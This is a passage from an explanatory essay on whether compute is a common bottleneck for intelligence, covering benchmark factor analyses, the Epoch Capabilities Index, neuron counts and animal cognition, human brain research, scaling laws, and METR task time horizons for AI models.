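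Kearns also fitted a standard factor model, in which one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. When he added model size and an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concluded that the general factor was illusory and that including size had revealed this. I don't think his results support this conclusion, because a version with the S-shaped relationship but without size had almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The shape of the curve seems to have made the difference. His full model also predicted scores on unseen tasks a little better than Ruan and colleagues' method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

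Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so the remaining correlation of 0.48 may partly reflect differences in the amount of text.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single score for every model is useful whatever the general factor turns out to be. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so a model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to link them through the models in between. Samuel Albanie, who named the "Compute Theory of Everything", was one of the team. Their formula is

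score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C now stands for the model's capability rather than its compute, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The first fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new one is, and every other model can then be placed on the same scale.

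The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Separate indices cover mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Anthropic has an internal version, AECI, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a profile titled *Epoch AI*.

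The formula does not include compute, so researchers can compare the index with training compute, or use it to estimate algorithmic progress, without assuming the answer. But the formula does assume that one number describes a model, so the existence of the index is not evidence for a general ability. Ho and colleagues wrote that they made this assumption for simplicity and that it is not strictly true. How closely the formula fits, and where it fails, is better evidence. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on a test of working out where a photograph was taken, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

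Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked systematically for patterns in AI models' benchmark scores. The first principal component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models, while the bottom five all came from OpenAI. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents.

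### From a common factor to a common limit

The same essay describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability.

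The made-up table of pupils shows why. The five pupils could instead be five AI companies, and the three tests could be benchmarks for coding, mathematics and images. If each company had a separate team for each benchmark, nothing one team learned helped another, and richer companies hired better teams, the scores and loadings could be exactly those in the table. The general factor would then measure the companies' wealth.

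Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, and the large sums developers spend on specialised training data are better evidence. But language models trained only to predict web text overtook many programs designed for a single language task, as one would expect in the deep world. The truth is probably a mixture. Even in a purely contingent world, compute could be a common limit because every team might need more of it, but each team would also need its own data.

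Shared training data would produce a common factor too. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text that mix arguments, worked sums, history and program code. A developer with a larger or cleaner collection can expect better results in all of these subjects, without necessarily using more compute.

Time has a similar effect. If you tested children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size because both increase with age. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks, but warned that the figure tends to be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. As with chess programs, compute and methods improved over the same years, so the correlation can't show how much each contributed.

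Finally, the factor depends on which tests are included. *ADELE technical blog* gives this as a reason why some studies of language models found one factor and others found three. Almost all the benchmarks are tasks that a model can do on a computer, so their common factor can't show whether lifting an egg has the same bottleneck as proving a theorem. A single scale also can't rank people and models correctly on every kind of test. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models have had the opposite profile.

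The inference also fails in reverse. If every developer used the same amount of compute, compute could not explain any correlation between scores, even if doubling it would improve every score.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

Some researchers doubt that general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then about to leave Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept "makes absolutely no sense". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the exchange.

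LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us because we don't notice the problems we can't solve. He gave the example of chess, which people play terribly compared with machines. He attributed this to a shortage of processing power, because people can't explore possible moves fast enough or hold enough of them in memory.

Hassabis answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer that can carry out any step-by-step computation. He argued that such a system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering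 had invented chess at all.

LeCun and three co-authors gave a longer answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every problem. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each. They prefer to judge an AI by how quickly it learns important new tasks.

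The argument is sound for the set of all possible problems, but most of those have no learnable pattern. The problems people care about have a lot in common. A model that has learned to follow a chain of reasoning can use that skill in both law and medicine without learning it again. How much different tasks share in this way has to be measured by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

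Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about whether "general" should describe what a system could learn with unlimited resources or what it can do with the resources it has. Neither position implies that compute is the main bottleneck. LeCun blamed limited speed and memory for humans' poor chess, but he also thinks that language models won't lead to human-level AI, however large they get. Hassabis has more faith in general systems, but he included data among the things they would need.

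## Are animal and human minds limited by the processing power of their brains?

LeCun explains why people play chess badly by treating the human brain as a computer with too little speed and memory. If all brains are limited in this way, animals and people whose brains can process more information should do better at many different tasks. Moravec concluded from this reasoning that elephants and sperm whales are probably more intelligent than people. Most biologists don't believe this, and some have looked for a better measure of a brain's processing power than its size.

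### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a quick way to count neurons. It turns brain tissue into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei, so counting those in a well-mixed sample gives the total. In *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reviewed the results for more than 30 species. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much, because the average neuron is also larger. Among primates, it weighs only 10 or 11 times as much. A rodent with a brain as heavy as a person's, about 1.5 kilograms, would have about 12 billion neurons. People have 86 billion, which is about what the primate trend predicts. She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that people's abilities may come simply from its large number of neurons.

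A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain uses about 516, or a quarter of the body's energy. Great apes probably can't find enough food to support a brain that size. Herculano-Houzel suggested that our ancestors could support one only after they learned to cook, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat.

She also predicted that people have more neurons than any other animal, but this was wrong. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and the researchers suspect that many of these deal with the trunk. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, weighed twice as much as a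 person's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion. The team took this as support for the view that the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters. That may well be right, but Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed counting the cortex and cerebellum together, and the elephant count can't give much support to a measure chosen after it.

Whales are a harder case. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a range of 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons for large-brained animals such as whales and elephants, but another estimate puts the long-finned pilot whale at about 37 billion, more than twice the human number. If the higher figure is correct, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than people have observed, or having more cortical neurons is not enough to make a species more intelligent.

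The biologists Dicke and Roth found that mammals' intelligence best matches a combination of four properties: the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, how far apart they are and how fast signals travel between them. This combination is closer to processing power than a simple neuron count, because signals take longer to cross a large brain with widely spaced neurons. However, a measure with four properties is also easier to fit to the ranking of animals that people already expect.

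### Ravens, cats and a transparent tube

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published a comparison of 36 species on two tests of self-control. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to an end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the other, the animal got used to finding food under one container, then watched an experimenter move the food to another and had to search there instead. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success across species, and brain size relative to the body had no significant effect.

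But 23 of the species were primates and only seven were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the tube test to three more kinds of bird in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016). The ravens succeeded on every trial, as chimpanzees had, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large. Jackdaws succeeded on 97% of trials, and gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large, succeeded on 94%. Kabadayi's team left out the second test, partly because each of MacLean's animals had only one trial on it.

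Neuron counts explain part of this result. Birds pack their neurons tightly, and a raven has about 2.2 billion, compared with Herculano-Houzel's estimate of 28 billion for a chimpanzee. The difference in neurons is therefore about thirteenfold, while the difference in brain size is 26-fold. The test was also too easy to separate the best performers, since two species that both score 100% could differ greatly on a harder one. The ravens' success shows only that a small brain is enough for this task.

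It's also doubtful that the tube test measures self-control alone. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that domestic cats could match apes when the tube was large, but succeeded less often when it was small. Another study is titled *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* Parrots are among the best animals at giving up a small reward to wait for a bigger one, so a bad score on the tube test would be surprising if both tests depended on the same general capacity. Kabadayi and colleagues pointed out that some birds in MacLean's study improved from trial to trial, perhaps because they were still learning what a transparent surface was.

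Insects provide evidence that some abilities need only a small brain. *Are bigger brains better?* (2009) describes simulated neural networks with very few neurons that can tell small numbers apart or sort things into categories. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues noted that fish with small brains also match primates on some tests. They were disputing Herculano-Houzel's proposal that *Tyrannosaurus rex*, whose forebrain may have had as many neurons as a monkey's, thought somewhat like one. They argued that neuron counts in birds and mammals tend to rise with body size, so a high count in a very large animal need not mean it was unusually clever.

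Within a group of similar animals, those with larger brains or more neurons often do better. The relationship is unreliable between distantly related groups, whose brains have different designs. Ruan and colleagues found a similar contrast within and between families of language models.

### Can a larger capacity produce a new kind of ability?

People do things that no other primate does, such as algebra, and it isn't obvious how more of the same brain tissue could explain that. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that a genetic increase in information capacity throughout the brain is enough to explain what is unique about human thought. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time.

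Most rival theories explain human intelligence by one special adaptation, such as one for grammar or for understanding other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that other animals manage simple versions of all these abilities. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys can learn the first one or two stages of a puzzle box from others, but in one study only children solved the third. People also do far better than other animals on tasks that don't involve grammar or other minds. In one, the learner sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees took an average of 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203, and six-year-olds took 96.

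A small increase in memory can make a new kind of rule learnable. Suppose an animal sees the sequence ABAB but can hold only three items in mind. It can't notice that AB occurs twice, so it can only memorise pieces of the sequence, which won't help it with CDCD. If it can hold a fourth item, it can learn the rule and apply it to any items. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a program that looks for the shortest rule that would generate a sequence. With fewer than four or five items, the rule was generally no shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner would have had no pattern to find. Analogies also need four items, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar".

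A comparison of a child with a bonobo fits this account. Researchers taught both to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months, and tested them for nine months when they were about two. The child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell "put some water in the coke" from the reverse, but had trouble with requests that named two objects, such as giving Kelly the peas and the sweet potatoes.

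The theory explains how a difference in degree could become a difference in kind, but the evidence that capacity is the cause is less direct. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure. Researchers mostly infer it from tests of learning and memory, and a low score could have other causes, such as lack of interest in the task. The theory is also as much about memory and communication within the brain as about the number of calculations, so it supports the broad version of the processing-power claim, which covers hardware in general, better than a version that counts only operations.

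### Does the cortex use one procedure everywhere?

If every part of the cortex works the same way, extra cortex could help with any ability, and a shortage could hold back all of them. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex is made of many copies of one small circuit, a narrow column of cells running through its thickness. On this hypothesis, the visual and auditory areas run the same basic procedure, and one handles sight and the other sound because their inputs and outputs differ.

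The best-known evidence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT operated on newborn animals so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally passes signals from the ear to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although their arrangement was less orderly. In a later experiment, the team rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light shown only to the normal side. When they showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for light, so they apparently saw it instead of hearing it.

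Similarly, in people who became blind early in life, the visual cortex responds when they read Braille, and they make more mistakes when researchers briefly disrupt this area with a magnetic pulse.

These experiments show that the cortex is flexible, but not that it is uniform. The original argument for identical columns relied partly on reports that every species has the same number of neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 11,000 in the elephant, 80,000 in people and 123,000 in the squirrel monkey. These counts rule out identical circuits, but they don't rule out a shared learning procedure, which could run on columns of different sizes much as one program can run on different computers.

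Other parts of the brain do different work. A person whose hippocampus is badly damaged on both sides can't form lasting memories of new events, however much healthy cortex remains. What the cortex learns also depends on its input. In the ferret experiments, the rewired cortex learned to see because it received signals from the eye, and more cortex would not have learned to see without those signals.

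### Cannell's ranking of brains and machines

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, went further in 2022 and put brains and artificial networks on one scale. He had argued since 2015 that the brain is mainly a general learning system whose abilities come from scale. In his model, the capability of an efficient system depends on the total computation it has used for learning:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each step and T is the number of steps, so for an artificial network P is simply training compute. For an animal, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) by 100 operations a second and by the number of seconds the animal takes to mature. A honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷ operations. These are some of the rows in his table:

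| System | Operations used for learning | Data, in bits | What it can do, according to Cannell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | 10⁸ | Live as a roundworm |
| DQN, an artificial network | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁹ | Play Atari games |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | 10¹² | Act as a "general robot" |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ | Play Go like a professional |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | 10¹³ | Ambush, play, explore |
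| Raven | 2 × 10²² | 10¹⁴ | Use tools, plan |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 5 × 10¹² | Do many language tasks |
| Human | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁶ | General intelligence |

The order looks sensible, and it covers fourteen powers of ten. Cannell thought it supported a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032. But the estimates are very rough. He put the uncertainty for brains at about a factor of ten, and his choice of signal rate affects the figures by more than that. Synapses can carry about 100 signals a second but average only about one. Cannell used the higher rate because he thought the brain's sparse signals do as much as a larger number of operations in an artificial network. Counting only the signals that occur would cut the human figure to about 10²³, below GPT-3's. The figures for all the animals would drop by a similar amount, so their order would stay the same, but the comparison with machines would change.

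The ranking by capability is also a matter of judgement. Cannell imagined a committee of experts who would agree that a person is more intelligent than a worm but might disagree about a dolphin and a crow. It's even less clear how to rank a cat against a program that plays only Go. He chose the examples himself, "semi-randomly" by his account, and they range so widely that almost any measure of size would rank worms below people.

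The third column is a bigger problem for the processing-power claim. The amount of data rises along with the computation from worm to bee to raven to human, and Cannell's formula assumes that a system's memory grows roughly in proportion to its data. We therefore can't tell from the animals in the table whether computation or data is the bottleneck.

He made the same point about whales. He accepted the high neuron count for the pilot whale, and explained its lack of technology partly by its shorter childhood and partly by the open ocean, which provides less data to learn from and little chance to use tools. He also thought language changed the situation for people by letting each brain learn from a compressed record of what earlier generations had discovered.

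### Children, chimpanzees and culture

In 2007, a group led by Esther Herrmann gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. If the children simply had more general processing power, they should have done better on both kinds of task.

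The experiment may have exaggerated the social difference, because the apes had to learn from human experimenters while the children dealt with their own species. The equal scores on physical tasks are also specific to that age. Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2014 that children matched chimpanzees and bonobos on physical tasks at two but were ahead by four, when their social lead had also grown. This fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that children's information capacity pulls ahead from about the age of three, but it also fits the view that early social skill lets children learn everything else from other people.

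Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is the best-known defender of this second view. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he argues that human brilliance comes less from individual intelligence than from sharing information in communities and across generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people lived partly on flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate a lot of it but did not know all the steps that make it safe, and Burke and Wills both died. They had the same kind of brain as the people around them but lacked knowledge that no individual could have worked out in a few weeks.

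In machine learning terms, culture is high-quality training data for each learner, and more neurons would be a poor substitute for it. Technology has also changed enormously over the last 10,000 years while the brain has not grown, which supports Henrich's view.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up among people, with daily teaching, still don't learn what children learn, as Cantlon and Piantadosi point out. They argue that learning from others is especially demanding because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. A chimpanzee would therefore be limited by its brain even with access to human culture, whereas an isolated person would be limited by not having that access. In the production function, brain capacity and culture seem to be complements, and which one limits learning depends on who is learning and where.

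Culture is also partly the stored result of earlier thinking. People had to discover how to prepare nardoo, probably through trial and error by many of them. A larger population has more brains working on such problems, so the amount of processing still matters in Henrich's account, but it is the processing done by a whole society over centuries.

### Brain size, speed and memory in people

Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences between people, which may have other causes than differences between species. In 2022, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis of brain volume and intelligence, combining 86 studies of more than 26,000 people. They found a correlation of 0.24, and most reasonable ways of analysing the data gave similar values.

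A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in test scores. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 points above average (0.24 × 15). Among people with the same brain volume, the standard deviation would still be about 14.6 points. Volume is a crude measure of processing power, and brain size varies far less among people than between a mouse and a person. But if processing power explains much of why some people do better on tests, it must do so mostly through differences other than brain size.

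Speed is a more direct measure of processing power, and children's development provides some of the best evidence for a general limit. As children grow, they get faster at mental arithmetic, mentally rotating shapes, searching memory and making simple movements, and their speed on all these tasks follows a similar curve. A common limit on processing would explain the similarity.

Among adults the connection is weaker. Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies in 2008 and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between speed on simple mental tasks and intelligence, the same as for brain volume. We can't tell from this correlation whether speed makes people do better on intelligence tests. Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues tried to find out in 2018 by giving volunteers nicotine, which can speed up mental processing. The volunteers responded faster, but their intelligence scores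 did not improve. The increase in speed was small, so speed could still have a modest effect on intelligence scores.

Working memory is more closely related to reasoning. When researchers combine several tests of each, the two typically share about half of their variation. One way to test whether memory limits reasoning is to enlarge people's working memory and see whether they reason better, and many companies have sold training programs that they claim do this. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 87 publications on this training. People improved on the tasks they practised and on similar ones, but there was no convincing improvement in reasoning. Practice probably teaches people tricks for particular tasks without increasing their memory capacity, so this is fairly weak evidence against a memory limit.

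Ageing changes mental speed more than any drug does. Older adults are slower on almost every timed task, and in 1996 the psychologist Timothy Salthouse proposed two ways this could harm their thinking. They may not finish the early steps of a problem in the time available. Even without a deadline, they may forget the result of an early step before they need it for a later one. The theory explains why people get worse at unfamiliar puzzles from early adulthood onwards, while their vocabulary, which depends mostly on what they have already learned, keeps growing into their sixties.

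Response times can be a misleading measure of processing speed, however. In 2022, Mischa von Krause and colleagues analysed more than a million people's answers to a simple sorting task, using a model that separates the speed of gathering evidence from other causes of delay. Responses slowed from about the age of 20, mostly because people became more cautious and took longer to see the item and press the key. The speed of gathering evidence hardly fell until about 60. The task was easy, so harder thinking may decline earlier, but much of the slowing in middle age is probably not due to slower processing.

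### Griffiths's three limits

Tom Griffiths, who studies psychology and computer science at Princeton, argued in 2020 that three limits together give human intelligence its character. People have limited time, because they must learn what they need within one life. They have limited computation, because each has only one brain, of fixed size. They have limited communication, because they can't copy the contents of one brain into another and must use slow channels such as speech.

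Each limit helps to explain a different human ability. Life is short, so people have to learn from few examples, and a child learns a language from far fewer words than a language model needs. The brain is small, so people break problems into parts and choose carefully what to think about. Someone planning a journey abroad, for example, first decides how to get to the airport, without considering every possible sequence of steps from the front door to the hotel. People can't copy their knowledge directly, so they need language, teaching, and institutions that let many people work on one problem. On this account, culture as Henrich describes it is a way around all three limits.

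Some of these limits are easy to observe. Most people can't understand the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" when they hear it, although they know all the words and the grammar. With pencil and paper to add to their memory, the same people can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed.

Machines and people differ in how much they are limited by processing power, by experience, and by how fast they can share what they learn. A developer can add computers, let a program play more games of Go than a person could in many lifetimes, and copy what it has learned to another machine in minutes. Doubling the speed of a person's brain would help less. They could think twice as much about each experience, but would have no more years in which to gain experience and no faster way to pass on what they learned.

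## Do different abilities improve together as computing power grows?

Engineers have been making computers more powerful for seventy years, and a few fields have records of both the computing power and the results. These records are a rough substitute for an experiment nobody can do, which is to give a brain ten times as many neurons and see which of its abilities improve. Thompson and colleagues used such records to study five fields, including chess and oil exploration.

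For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so its slope is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for. The last column of the table comes from a stricter test, which compares only the changes from one measurement to the next.

| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing power | Variation explained | Variation explained in the stricter test |
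|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 37% |
| Oil exploration by BP | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 18% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |

Elo is a rating system for players. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% against them.

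In all five fields, steady gains needed exponential growth in computing power. By the table's figures, making a three-day forecast one degree more accurate takes about a thousand times the computing power, and making it two degrees more accurate takes about a million times. The average error in the US weather agency's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Between 1956 and 2017, the agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold.

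### What the regressions can't separate

Computing power and performance both rose over the years, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The stricter test reduces this problem, and it shows a much weaker relationship in every field except protein folding, which has only four changes to compare. In chess the relationship is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and in weather it is significant only for the three-day forecast. But the test can miss a real effect, because programmers may need years to make good use of a new machine.

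Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on a different argument for causation. Before buying a faster computer, forecasters can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. This is good evidence that more computation helps, but it doesn't show how much of the past improvement came from computation alone. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Neil Thompson explained that users must constantly redesign their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more computing power. The 94% attributed to computing power for weather therefore includes the effect of those redesigns.

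The effect of redesign may be largest in protein folding. The 87% comes from only five programs, including DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and 2, which differ in method as well as in computing power. An appendix covers the Rosetta@home project, which kept its method and used more computing power. According to the regression table, a tenfold increase in computing power added only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, compared with 6.7 across the five programs. The appendix's text gives 3% to 8%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. If the table is right, most of the gain that accompanied more computing power also needed a better method.

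Models that learn from data have since changed how weather and protein prediction use computing power. Each traditional forecast simulates the physics of the atmosphere from scratch. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, learned from about forty years of reconstructed weather records and can produce a ten-day forecast on a single chip in under a minute. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Much of the computation has moved from making each prediction to training the model, and training needs data that faster computers can't supply by themselves.

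### Direction, rate and limit

Two skills can improve together but at different rates and with different limits. For example, extra practice might improve someone's piano and violin playing, but the violin playing might improve half as fast and then stop improving because the violin is a bad one.

All five fields improved as computing power grew. The claim that computing power limits all five needs more evidence than this.

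Even their rates of improvement are hard to compare, because Elo points and degrees measure different things. Thompson and colleagues also calculated percentage gains, and found that 1% more computing power went with a 0.05% higher Elo rating and a 0.02% to 0.04% smaller forecast error. But the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the percentages without changing the result of any game.

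Prediction error allows a better comparison. In 2020, Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI trained the same type of network on images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematics problems. In each case, the error fell towards a floor along a curve of the same mathematical form, a power law:

error above the floor = k/Cᶜ

C is the training compute, k is a constant, and the exponent c determines how fast the error falls. As compute increased, the best model size grew at nearly the same rate for every kind of data, but the error fell at different rates. Small differences in c greatly change how much compute is needed. Halving the error above the floor takes about a thousand times the compute (2¹⁰) if c is 0.1, and about a million times (2²⁰) if c is 0.05.

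In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues found that only changing the task altered the exponent much, according to *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). Other choices just moved the whole curve up or down. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says a leading explanation is that the exponents reflect patterns in the data, such as how easily it can be compressed. If this is right, performance in different subjects will usually improve at different rates.

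Board games are a simpler case, because a program can learn by playing against itself and needs no other data. In 2021, Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, on boards of several sizes. On each board, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the program played almost perfectly. Larger boards needed more compute to reach the same level of play. Compute was the main limit on every board, but these were all versions of one game with exact rules, so the result is weak evidence about abilities that differ more.

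### Knowledge and reasoning

Roberts and colleagues compared two abilities that developers usually train together in language models, answering factual questions and programming. They used programming as a stand-in for reasoning. They trained models with nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget, they varied model size and gave larger models less text to keep the total computation the same.

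The best models for factual questions were larger and were trained on less text than the best models for programming, probably because facts are harder to compress. A network can learn one rule of a programming language and use it in thousands of programs, but it must store each composer's date of birth separately. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that the amount a network can memorise grows in proportion to its number of parameters.

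The training text could also have caused the difference, since it contained about three times as much factual material as code. The team tested this by training the models again with different proportions. When the text contained more about either subject, the best model for that subject was larger. But with equal proportions, factual questions still needed a larger model than programming did. Increasing the share of code also improved programming more than moving up to the next compute budget did.

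Roberts and colleagues had enough compute to run this check only at their smallest budget, which was less than a ten-millionth of the compute used for today's largest models. The difference between abilities may also shrink with scale, since the best model size varied by more than 30% with the choice of test text at the smallest budget but by little more than 10% at the three largest. Programming is also only one kind of reasoning. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) fitted scaling laws to several kinds of test and found that the fit was worse for reasoning tests, so any estimate of how fast reasoning improves is less certain.

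These results are stronger evidence against the two abilities improving at the same rate than against their sharing a limit. Both improved with more compute, but a developer who wanted only one would allocate that compute differently.

### How long a task can a model complete?

It's hard to tell from a small fall in prediction error what new tasks a model can do. METR, a research non-profit, instead times skilled people on a set of tasks, then tests which of those tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, about half of two-hour tasks and few eight-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours, however quickly it works.

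The horizon of the best models on METR's software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other abilities, using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

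The horizons differed enormously in length and less in growth rate, but differences in growth rate compound. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while one growing at Tesla's rate only doubles.

Some of the differences had causes other than compute. One computer-use benchmark's developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools might therefore have helped more than a larger model, although METR noted that inaccurate clicks may not explain the low scores on a second computer-use benchmark. A video's length hardly affected the difficulty of questions about it, so METR did not estimate a horizon for video questions.

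Many of these estimates are rough. METR had to guess how long people would need for some tasks, and it had few benchmarks with short horizons. Even for software, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that human working time predicts a software task's difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Errors of this size could easily hide a modest difference between two fields, but they are unlikely to explain a 40-fold one.

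The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a newer comparison, using horizons for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that these horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, at an 80% success rate. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period. The similar rates aren't very surprising, because breaking into software and writing it use many of the same skills. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's cyber trend had predicted.

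The horizons also show progress over time, not per unit of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in software horizons (range 31% to 71%) and attributes the rest to compute. METR also warns that benchmark tasks are usually easy to score, which makes them easy to train on. Abilities without such tasks could be improving more slowly without anyone measuring the difference. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR still expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

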